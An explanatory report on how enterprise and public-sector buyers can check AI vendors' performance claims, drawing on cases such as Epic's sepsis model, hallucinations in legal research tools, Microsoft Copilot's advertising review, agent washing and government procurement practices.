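# Can enterprise buyers verify that deployed AI systems perform as claimed?

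## What a performance claim says and why buyers find it hard to check

Companies and public agencies buy AI systems to read documents, answer customers, write code and draft legal or medical text. Vendors usually support the sale with a performance claim, a statement that the system achieves a given result on a given kind of work. To verify the claim, a buyer has to compare the system's output with the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the real outcome. A clerk can sometimes do that in an afternoon, but in other cases nobody can do it at a reasonable price.

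In an invented example, a wholesaler's clerks key 10,000 supplier invoices a month into the accounts by hand. A vendor offers to take over most of that work with an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the matching purchase order and queues the payment. The vendor's salespeople call it "95% accurate", which is believable, since *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports an overall accuracy of 94% for one tool that pulls data out of invoices. The wholesaler's finance director wants to know how many of next month's payments will be wrong, but the claim does not support the obvious answer of 500.

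### The five parts of a claim

A complete claim names the task, the cases it covers, the metric, the configuration and the date. The vendor's claim might then read: "In October 2026, version 4.2 of the agent, with standard settings and a connection to the customer's purchase orders, queued the correct payment for 95% of 2,000 invoices drawn at random from those that three wholesalers received in August." In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) similarly describes any evaluation result by its object, population, conditions, outcome and period, and asks whether each still matches when the result is applied to a new setting.

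If a claim doesn't name the task, "accurate" could refer to reading the invoice or to paying it. The 94% tool only reads invoices. Paying correctly also requires the right purchase order, the right supplier account and no second payment for the same delivery. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 simulated business workflows, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and checked the records each agent left in the database. Many of the failed runs had ended normally after valid actions. An agent can understand a request, call the right tool and still change the wrong customer's record.

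The test cases matter just as much. A vendor may have tested on clean PDFs from large suppliers, while the wholesaler gets phone photographs of delivery notes. Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, advertised over 98% accuracy across all types of text. The US consumer-protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alleged that Workado's model was trained to classify only academic writing, whereas its customers submitted marketing copy. The detector correctly identified about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025).

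Leaving out the metric distorts the finance director's estimate the most. Suppose the agent processes 10,000 invoices a month, each with ten fields, and reads 95% of fields correctly. It then gets 5,000 fields wrong a month, but the number of invoices with errors depends on how those errors are spread. If they are concentrated in bad scans where all ten fields are wrong, 500 invoices have errors. If they occur independently, about 40% of invoices (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or 4,000, have at least one. If no invoice has more than one error, 5,000 invoices are wrong. An average over fields also counts a wrong invoice date the same as a wrong bank account. In tests on one set of clean invoices, *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025) found that models extracted the IBAN (international bank account number) significantly less accurately than the other fields.

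Some vendors devise their own metrics. Pieces Technologies, which sells documentation software to hospitals, claimed that its products had a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that a model generates. The Texas attorney general argued that the company's error rates were inaccurate. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces settled, denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. A hospital could not use such a rate without knowing which errors count as severe and who counted them.

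A system's configuration is the model version, instructions, settings, tools and data connections it runs with. Much of it is in the harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. Studies disagree about how much the harness affects scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a public set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), however, reports that across three models, three harnesses and 642 tasks, the harness explained 0.3% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. The harness's 0.3% share corresponds to a typical spread of under three percentage points in success rate. The harness did affect cost, as one model used 1.3 million tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) per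 solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

Other comparisons suggest that both results can be right. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that harnesses affect scores in particular pairings with models, and that the same harness can raise one model's score and lower another's. It also cites a harness that scored 19.1% or 73.4% on the same benchmark, depending on how thoroughly the testers had connected it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agreement between harnesses on how to rank the same models ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. A buyer therefore cannot predict a harness's effect from results for a different pairing, and needs a figure for the specific model and harness being sold.

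The date of a performance claim is easy to overlook. A vendor can replace a product's model without changing the product's name, and the wholesaler's suppliers can redesign their invoices at any time. As Reynolds notes, a result for one model build, database index and work period does not apply to later ones just because the name is the same.

### Four kinds of claim

"95% accurate" is a claim about output quality. Verifying it requires a sample of cases like the buyer's own, each with a correct answer that someone determined without seeing the agent's answer.

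A vendor who calls an agent dependable is claiming that it works reliably over repeated runs. Language models work partly by chance, so the same invoice can go through on Monday and fail on Tuesday. One pass through a test set can't measure this, so the tester has to run each case many times with nothing changed. Li and colleagues ran every workflow 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of single runs but got only 47.53% of the workflows right all 20 times. On the rest, it succeeded a little over a third of the time on average. The gap was wider for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 51.70% of the workflows in a single run, 10.93% every time, and 89.35% at least once in 20 attempts. A vendor who can retry that many times before a demonstration could therefore show a success on 89.35% of the workflows, while a customer whose refund goes through the agent once gets the 51.70%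 success rate.

Consistency also involves more than success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separately measures whether an agent takes a similar path each time and whether it uses similar amounts of computing and money, which matter for auditing and budgeting, respectively.

Other claims concern business outcomes, such as that an agent will cut the cost of processing invoices by 40%. An agent could read every invoice correctly and still not save that much. To check the claim, the buyer has to estimate what costs would have been without the system (the counterfactual) and watch for selection effects, which arise here if clerks pass the easy invoices to the agent and keep the difficult ones. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, advises buyers to agree on a baseline and written success measures before launch. A baseline is not enough,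 however, when other things change along with the software. In Sweeney's own success story, administrative overhead at a vision care practice she worked with fell 35% within 60 days, but the practice had trained its staff and integrated its systems as part of the same project, so the before-and-after figure cannot separate the software's effect from the rest.

An identity claim concerns what the vendor delivers, not how well it works. The buyer pays for a specific version of a named model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) formally describes the problem as one in which a provider advertises one model, with its own probability distribution over responses, but may serve another, intentionally or not. The substitute could be a smaller member of the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned variant or an unrelated model. A provider could also substitute the model for only some requests,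 in which case no single response would reveal the practice.

The evidence has to be statistical, and even honest providers run the same model in different ways. An auditor must therefore test whether the responses fit any legitimate deployment of the model, which is harder than comparing them with one reference copy. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes such a test, which takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in recorded charges. However, the auditor has to score the responses on their own hardware, and the paper's targets were models that anyone can download. If the wholesaler's vendor uses a closed model, the wholesaler has no copy to score the responses with. It may also see only queued payments and not the model's raw text.

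### Who can see and change each layer

The wholesaler's agent, like most products of its kind, consists of layers that belong to different parties.

| Layer | In the invoice example | Who can observe it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model the vendor rents from a developer | The developer in full; the vendor through its responses | The developer; the vendor by choosing another model |
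| Harness | Instructions, memory, tools, rules for retrying | The vendor | The vendor |
| Vendor's application | Matching rules, approval screens, link to the accounts | The vendor; the buyer through screens and whatever logs the vendor provides | The vendor; the buyer within the settings on offer |
| Buyer's data and staff | Supplier records, purchase orders, clerks who review doubtful cases | The buyer | The buyer, and suppliers who alter their invoices |

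Outside auditors can usually check a vendor's claims no better than customers can. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that both typically work after the fact through a fixed user interface, without control over prompts or access to internal logs. The vendor, in turn, does not know which invoices will arrive or how carefully the clerks will check them. Reynolds concludes that checking every step from test score to finished work requires both the developer and the organisation that uses the system. The organisation needs notice of changes and enough detail to freeze the configuration it tests, and the developer needs reports of failures that its own tests did not cover.

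Multiplying the agent's error rate by the share of errors the clerks miss does not reliably give the error rate for payments, because the two figures may cover different kinds of error. An agent that gets 95% of invoices right, with clerks who catch nine errors in ten, may therefore not produce the 99.5% correct payments that the calculation predicts. Reynolds gives a legal example. Suppose a model answers 90% of test questions correctly, and lawyers who review a product's memos catch 99% of invented citations. Both figures can be true while a fifth of the finished memos omit a controlling case, because neither study measured omissions. The wholesaler's clerks might likewise catch every misread amount but miss duplicate invoices, each of which looks correct on its own. Even when two studies count the same errors, the reviewers' catch rate can depend on the system, since a better system may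 make fewer but more plausible mistakes.

Vendors of legal-research tools advertised "hallucination-free" citations because their products retrieve text from trusted databases. They inferred the reliability of the whole system's output from one layer. Reynolds cites a preregistered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which found that tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

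### Information asymmetry, experience goods and credence goods

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a trade knows more than the other. George Akerlof argued in 1970 that buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will pay only for average quality. That price is too low for the best sellers, so they leave. Average quality then drops, and the price drops with it, until mostly poor products ("lemons") remain. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents that advertise their skills to one another.

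An accuracy figure can slow this process without stopping it. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people make decisions about loans, skin images and hotel reviews, either alone or by delegating to one of ten simulated AI systems. A third of the poor systems, or lemons, had a high accuracy score, as a real system might if its test data were unlike its customers' data. When three of the ten systems were lemons, seven of the eight with high scores were good, but when nine were lemons, only one of the four with high scores was. Showing the scores improved people's choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though the benefit shrank where lemons dominated. Participants who also saw the systems' hidden quality avoided lemons but were too cautious, delegating only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right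 90% of the time.

Those participants learned the right answer after every decision, which few buyers do. An older classification sorts goods by how much a buyer learns from using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of search goods, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of experience goods, whose quality becomes clear with use. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality stays hard to judge even after use. Repair services are a typical example. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed a new part or whether the mechanic fitted one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the old advice to ask for the replaced part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer argue that markets for such goods can work if, among other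 conditions, the customer can verify what the expert did or the expert is liable for an inadequate result.

The invoice agent is mostly an experience good, because payments have a right answer that the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's complaints reveal within weeks. Demand forecasts are also experience goods, since sales eventually confirm or refute them, and so is software code to the extent that tests cover what it should do. A contract summary is closer to a credence good, because it can read well but leave out the clause that matters, and the person who asked for it wanted to avoid reading the contract. Applicant screening is harder to check in one respect, because the employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. Fairness and security are also closer to credence goods. *AI Certification* (2021) says that outsiders can recognise such attributes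 only as trends over repeated observation, and it distinguishes them from "Potemkin" attributes, which nobody can identify without inside information. The identity of the model is close to a Potemkin attribute for a buyer who uses it through a vendor's application, even if the invoices are easy to check.

These uses differ more in how hard it is to find out the correct answer than in the technology. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) gave 1,263 people an estimation task with advice from an algorithm, and found that participants could not verify the quality of the advice. Explaining how the algorithm worked helped them recognise bias but made their decisions markedly worse. Revealing the correct answer after each round improved their decisions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that early products succeeded where checking was intuitive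 and easy, as with chatbots and images, and that checking becomes harder when feedback is slow and expertise is scarce.

If each invoice takes five minutes, a clerk can establish the correct entries for 400 invoices in about 33 hours. Reynolds sketches a deliberately demanding test of a legal assistant that also uses 400 cases and has two lawyers independently list the controlling authorities for each one. If each list takes two hours, the lawyers will spend 1,600 hours on them before anyone scores a memo. The wholesaler still has to check its invoices to be sure of finding overpayments, because a supplier will telephone if the agent underpays it but may not if the agent overpays it.

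## How vendors arrive at their performance figures

To arrive at 95%, the invoice agent's vendor had to choose test invoices, set up the agent, decide how many times to run it, score the payments and select which results to publish. Each of these decisions can raise the figure without making any published statement false.

### Decisions that raise a score

If the agent pays 98% of clean PDF invoices correctly but only 80% of photographed ones, it will score 96.2% on a test set with nine PDFs for every photograph, and 89% at a wholesaler that receives equal numbers of both. The choice of test questions similarly affects scores for legal research tools. *VLAIR*, published in October 2025 by the US evaluation company Vals AI, compared four products on 200 questions. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, but there were only 14 of these, so they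 reduced the overall average by about one point. A law firm that works mostly across state lines would see most of the 14-point drop.

A system also does well on cases it has seen before. Benchmark questions and answers circulate on the web, where developers collect training text, and a vendor that rents its model from another company may not know what it was trained on. If a model has memorised a fifth of the answers and can solve 70% of the remaining questions, it scores 76%. A vendor gets much the same effect by adjusting an agent's instructions until it handles the test invoices correctly and then reporting the score on those invoices. Vals AI withheld its questions from vendors so that they could not tune their products to the test.

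Public benchmarks become less useful over time even without leaks. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of 164 short Python problems, and OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of them on the first try. In their review *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) found that the early programming benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the results to separate them. They also found that models generate code reliably but are weak at detecting faults in it, which is a large part of a programmer's job. Measured effects on programmers' productivity range from a clear gain to a slowdown. Michels and colleagues suspect that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less with long-established software, or even slows programmers down there, though no study in their review was designed to test this. If they are right, a company with twenty-year-old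 software should discount any figure based on small, new problems.

The tested configuration may be better than the one customers get. A vendor could test with the most expensive model, let it reason for longer and have another model check each answer, then sell a cheaper default. *Parthenon Law* (2026) introduced a harness for legal work and added it to existing agents without changing the model. On a benchmark of 1,251 legal assignments, the share of grading criteria met rose by 7.4 to 13.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini met 82.0% of the criteria with the harness, while the larger GPT-5.5 met 79.8% without it.

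Ordinary product settings can matter as much. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked LexisNexis's research assistant, Lexis+ AI, 24 questions about state unemployment law in two modes. It got 83% right when they selected three states at a time and 66% when they selected all the states at once. The gap is only about four answers, so its size is uncertain, but half of the 24 answers changed between modes. LexisNexis could truthfully publish the 83%, although it advertises the fifty-state survey, the mode that scored 66%.

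Repeated attempts can raise a score in two ways. A tester can give the system several tries at each case and count any success, which raised the score of Li and colleagues' smaller model from 51.70% to 89.35%. Or the tester can run the whole test several times and report the best run. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 invoices right, its score has a standard deviation of four points from run to run (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04), and the best of ten runs will average about 86%. Trying ten sets of instructions and publishing the best score has the same effect, even if all ten sets are equally good. With 2,000 invoices, the best of ten runs will average only about 1.4 points above 80%.

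The scorer also has to decide what counts as success. The median assignment in the Parthenon test has 57 grading criteria. As with invoice fields, a system can meet a high share of criteria and still produce many flawed documents. If a system meets 90% of criteria and its misses are independent, it will meet all 57 on only about one assignment in 400, though it will do so more often if its misses cluster. A partner who has to sign the finished document needs to know how often the system meets every criterion. *Parthenon Law* reports both measures, but a vendor that wanted to impress could publish only the share of criteria met.

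Vendors then choose which results to announce. Alexi, one of the companies in the Vals comparison, issued a press release comparing its 80% accuracy with the 71% scored by a group of lawyers working without generative AI. The release compared Alexi with ChatGPT on citing valid primary law, where Alexi was ahead, rather than on accuracy, where both scored 80%.

Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part in the October 2025 test but did not want its results made public, according to the trade publication Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). LexisNexis withdrew from Vals AI's first report in February 2025, saying that a major product upgrade had made the analysis out of date, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). That may well be true, but a vendor with poor scores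 could give the same reason, so comparisons that allow withdrawal will tend to make the remaining products look better.

### The Epic sepsis model

One way to find out how much these decisions matter is external validation, in which someone other than the developer tests the model on data the developer did not use. The best-known example of a purchased AI model failing such a test is one that Epic, which sells electronic health record systems, supplied to hospitals. The model scored inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic has since replaced it.

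*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital system. It found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis.

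*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, and Michigan's figure was not the lowest. Epic's figure was therefore achievable at some hospitals and far too high for others. Differences in how studies evaluate the model can account for part of such a spread. The model updates its prediction during a stay, so one study may judge it by each patient's highest score and another by every prediction.

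Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the first version used one fixed formula everywhere, whereas Epic's customers train the second on local data, with a newer standard definition of sepsis. The second version performs better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 inpatient encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It also found large differences between institutions and many false alarms, and it recommends that each hospital validate the model locally.

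A model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients develop it, and that a model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 15% of the rest. It will raise 400 correct alerts and 1,425 false ones. A hospital needs to know how many false alerts to expect so it can staff the response, and it can't get that number from the AUC.

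### Legal research tools and invented citations

The legal research vendors LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, based their claims to avoid hallucinations on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, software searches a database for relevant documents, and a language model uses them to write an answer.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested these promises with 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not select the ones that the tools got wrong. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 were about law that varies by court or had changed, 22 rested on a false premise and 30 were about simple facts. The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool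 refused to answer or gave no source for its main points. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with 85.4% of the original grades.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
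| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI completed far fewer answers, and nearly half of those were hallucinated. A vendor could report a hallucination rate of either 17% or 46% for the same output, depending on whether it counted the refusals. LexisNexis instead compared accurate responses, announcing in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its tool gave them at more than three times the rate of its competitor's. That was correct for Ask Practical Law AI, the only Thomson Reuters tool in the study's first version.

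LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" citations may hold in a narrow sense, because Lexis+ AI linked to documents that exist. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, the tool named a real case that another judge had decided. Such an error is harder to catch than an invented case, since the lawyer has to open the source and read it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should check whether the cited authority supports each important claim in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date.

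Both vendors disputed the results. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, and when the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead, it objected that the product was not intended for that use, according to a statement on infoDOCKET. It gave them access to the Westlaw tool after the first version of the study came out.

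Thomson Reuters responded to the Westlaw results in June 2024 by saying that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers had graded the answers to each of several hundred real research questions, and a more senior lawyer had settled their disagreements. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, suggested that the researchers had included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. This could explain part of the gap between 90% and 42%, but probably not all of it, because the tools were most accurate on false-premise questions, which are among the less typical, and less accurate on the kinds that lawyers ask at work. The two tests may also have defined accuracy differently, but Dahn's reply does not define it.

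A newer test of the same market, the October 2025 Vals comparison, used questions and model answers supplied by law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product had written them. The three specialist tools scored between 78% and 81% on accuracy, about the same as ChatGPT, but averaged six points more for citing relevant and valid sources. The market leaders, LexisNexis and Westlaw, were absent, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out, so the results cannot show whether their tools had improved.

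Afane and colleagues did test both companies' products, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the fifty states. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI said yes too often. It found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI missed most of the provisions, finding only 29%, though 69% of its yes answers were right. Westlaw AI was at some disadvantage because the researchers had to shorten the context they gave it to fit its limit of 300 characters per query, which its customers also face.

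These scores don't contradict the roughly 80% in the Vals comparison, because only one of the Vals questions called for a fifty-state survey, and every participant struggled with it. The Vals results are more relevant to a firm that needs answers to single-state questions, and those of Afane and colleagues to a firm that wants state-by-state surveys. Both may be out of date. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that studies of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes rapidly, and that each one covers particular tools on particular tasks.

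Afane and colleagues also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to develop. It scored 83% against an answer key that US Department of Labor attorneys had compiled over more than six months. The researchers then reviewed the 181 cases in which STARA had apparently reported a law that did not exist, and found that the attorneys had overlooked a real provision in 135 of them. With those corrections, STARA scored 92%. The researchers did not rescore the commercial tools with the corrected key because they lacked the resources to check all of those tools' errors. The fair comparison is therefore between STARA's original 83% and the commercial tools' 64% and 58%. STARA takes about 50 minutes to survey the fifty states on one question, even with several tasks running at once, while the commercial vendors promise results in minutes.

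### How user opinion becomes a productivity claim

Unlike the legal studies, which compared answers with the law, some productivity claims rest on what users think of a product. Microsoft advertised Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, with the statement that 67% of users "say they are more productive" over 6 weeks, 70% over 10 weeks and 75% over a longer period. The National Advertising Division (NAD, 2025), which the US advertising industry set up to review advertising, examined the evidence for this and other Copilot claims.

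The percentages came from a survey of 885 business users, who rated their agreement with statements about Copilot's benefits on a five-point scale. Microsoft published the share who reported being more productive, grouped by length of use. These figures do not measure output, though a finance director could easily read them that way. A user can agree after saving two minutes a day or two hours, or after saving no time and merely enjoying the work more. The increase from 67% to 75% is also hard to interpret because it compares users with different amounts of experience. Employees who found Copilot useless may have stopped using it before the tenth week, which would raise the last figure even if nobody's opinion changed.

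NAD concluded that the survey showed perceived productivity and did not support an objective claim. It noted that people know Copilot is supposed to make them productive, which may bias their answers. NAD found that the word "say" did not solve the problem, because the exact percentages and time periods made the claim look objective. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

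Microsoft withdrew five other claims during the review, including "Completing everyday tasks 29% faster" and a projected return on investment of 112% to 457% over three years. It said it did so in the ordinary course of business. NAD did not examine these claims on their merits, so their withdrawal does not show that they were false.

NAD accepted some of Microsoft's other claims, finding that Copilot could summarise documents and draft text as described. Microsoft had not stated next to these claims that Copilot could summarise at most 80,000 words or rewrite at most 3,000, but its usage data showed that few customers reached these limits. NAD objected to the suggestion that Copilot worked "seamlessly" across a customer's data, because Business Chat users had to copy text into Word or PowerPoint by hand. Microsoft argued that business customers could ask questions during a sales process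 that typically lasts about nine months, but NAD replied that later explanations cannot correct a misleading advertisement.

Microsoft welcomed NAD's findings on Copilot's functions, disagreed with its conclusions about Microsoft's phrasing and what that phrasing implied, and said it would follow the recommendations. NAD worked from demonstrations, internal data and studies that Microsoft submitted, and did not measure how much time anyone saved.

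### Agent washing

The word "agent" is also a kind of performance claim, since it implies that a product can work out its own steps. The research firm Gartner uses the term "agent washing" for the rebranding of assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation (RPA), which repeats fixed steps, without adding substantial agentic capabilities. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) reported Gartner's June 2025 estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were real. The number depends heavily on what Gartner counts as agentic, so it is better evidence that relabelling is widespread than of its exact extent. In December 2026 Sweeney was still complaining that vendors too often sell a label.

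Alex Goryachev writes on his blog that a genuine agent plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and adjusts, while remembering what it has already tried. The wholesaler could test the invoice agent for this behaviour by submitting an invoice with a mistyped purchase order number. Simple automation will find no match and stop, or pass the invoice to a clerk. An agent should search again by supplier, date or amount, check whether the order it finds fits the delivery, and then either continue or tell the clerk what is missing. The log should show the failed search and a different next step. A vendor may have scripted a response to common errors, so the wholesaler should invent several obstacles and not announce them. It could also disconnect the purchase order database halfway through a task.

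An agent that passes such a test can still pay the wrong supplier. If nearly all invoices follow the same format, RPA may be cheaper and more predictable. The label matters to the wholesaler mainly when it is paying for an ability to adapt and its invoices require that ability.

### The vendors' case for general figures and limited disclosure

Vendors have good reasons not to publish everything. No general figure can fit every customer, as the spread of results for Epic's first sepsis model shows, and a vendor cannot test its product on records it has never seen. Thomson Reuters reasonably asks outsiders to test products for their intended purpose. Fast development can also make results outdated. Vals AI collected its answers in July 2025 and published the scores in October, and a vendor might have changed its product in between.

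If a vendor publishes its test questions and answers, later scores can become less meaningful because developers may train on them, deliberately or not. Instructions and search methods can also be trade secrets. Afane and colleagues call it understandable that companies protect them, but the secrecy kept the researchers from determining whether a wrong answer came from a statute missing from the database or from a search that failed to find it.

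These arguments justify keeping most test questions and the software's inner workings private. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the number and source of the cases, the product settings, the number of runs, the scoring rules or the share of refusals, because nobody can memorise a test from those. Vals AI published its question types, scoring criteria, collection dates and a sample of the questions. Thomson Reuters explained who had graded its answers but did not give the exact number of questions or the mix of topics. A buyer could request these details in a vendor questionnaire. The company did agree that there was "a clear need for third-party evaluation", and proposed a consortium with the Stanford researchers to develop shared legal benchmarks.

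## What buyers ask for and what vendors disclose

The wholesaler could ask its vendor where the 95% came from. How much it learns will depend on when it asks, who reads the answer and whether it is willing not to buy. Most of the evidence on such questions comes from public agencies, because they document their purchases better than companies do.

### How a purchase runs

A formal purchase of an AI system goes through roughly these steps, though many buyers skip some of them.

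| Step | What the buyer does | Performance evidence | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Describes the work and the result it needs | Its current error rate and costs, if it has measured them | Buyer |
| Questionnaire or tender | Sends questions and scores the written answers | Test figures, customer references | Vendor |
| Demonstration | Watches the product work | A few cases, often chosen by the vendor | Vendor |
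| Pilot | Tries the product on a limited amount of real work | Results on its own cases | Buyer, often with the vendor's help |
| Award | Signs the contract | Any performance level that the contract requires | Both |

The pilot is the only step that gives the buyer new results on its own cases, and buyers can easily skip it. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) draws on 23 hours of interviews with employees of seven US cities. In one city's software purchase, ten employees scored each written proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. Cities had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled system, and once problems appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to.

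The cities' IT departments also reviewed purchases, mostly for security, usability, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing systems. They did not usually ask whether the software worked, because buyers tend to assume that ordinary software does what its programmers intended. One employee said their team never discussed the risk of wrong answers with the vendor when buying a chatbot.

Buyers can also receive too much information. In 2023 NHS England funded 12 regional networks of hospital trusts to buy AI that helps staff read chest X-rays and CT scans. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) covers ten of these networks, which received between four and nine tenders each. Several panel members said the documents were too long or too technical to support an informed decision, and some doubted their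 ability to tell the tenders apart. Few vendors had tailored their tenders to the local IT systems described in the specification, and panel members thought a demonstration on those systems could have helped. The three networks studied most closely signed their contracts between four and ten months late.

### AI that arrives without a formal purchase

Much of the AI in the seven cities went through none of these steps. Employees signed up for free tools, paid for cheap ones with a purchasing card, accepted donations or adopted a contract that another government had negotiated. One IT leader said his department struggled to learn of small purchases before they happened. Cities set price thresholds to concentrate on risky projects, but the price of an AI tool is a poor guide to its risks. For example, an employee in the same leader's city used a free transcription tool that could have exposed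 residents' information.

Vendors also add AI features to software that customers already have. Employees in several cities struggled to turn off such features, and one city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a similar case. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. GSA had set no requirement for a chatbot, so it had no agreed standard for judging this one.

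Hospitals get much of their AI from the company that supplies their electronic health records. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals. Of those that used predictive AI, 74% had models from their records vendor. The share was 61% for generative AI, which hospitals got from other companies more often than they did predictive AI. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. The increase may partly reflect who filled in the survey, but a hospital that does not know who developed its models does not know whom to ask for test results.

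### The GovAI FactSheet

Buyers that ask vendors for information often use a standard questionnaire. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public-sector organisations, publishes one called the AI FactSheet, with 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, training data, testing, performance and governance. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson et al., 2026) analyses 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025 and draws on interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies.

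Two of the researchers scored the forms with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. An answer scores 1 if it contains little or no relevant information and 2 if it contains some, such as a test result with no method. To score 3 on performance, a vendor has to give its method and results and say who ran the tests and when it repeats them.

Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms scoring 3. On evaluation, 22 forms scored 1, and no form scored 3 for its answer about performance metrics. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a metric. Scores for training data were no better, with 22 forms scoring 1. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods".

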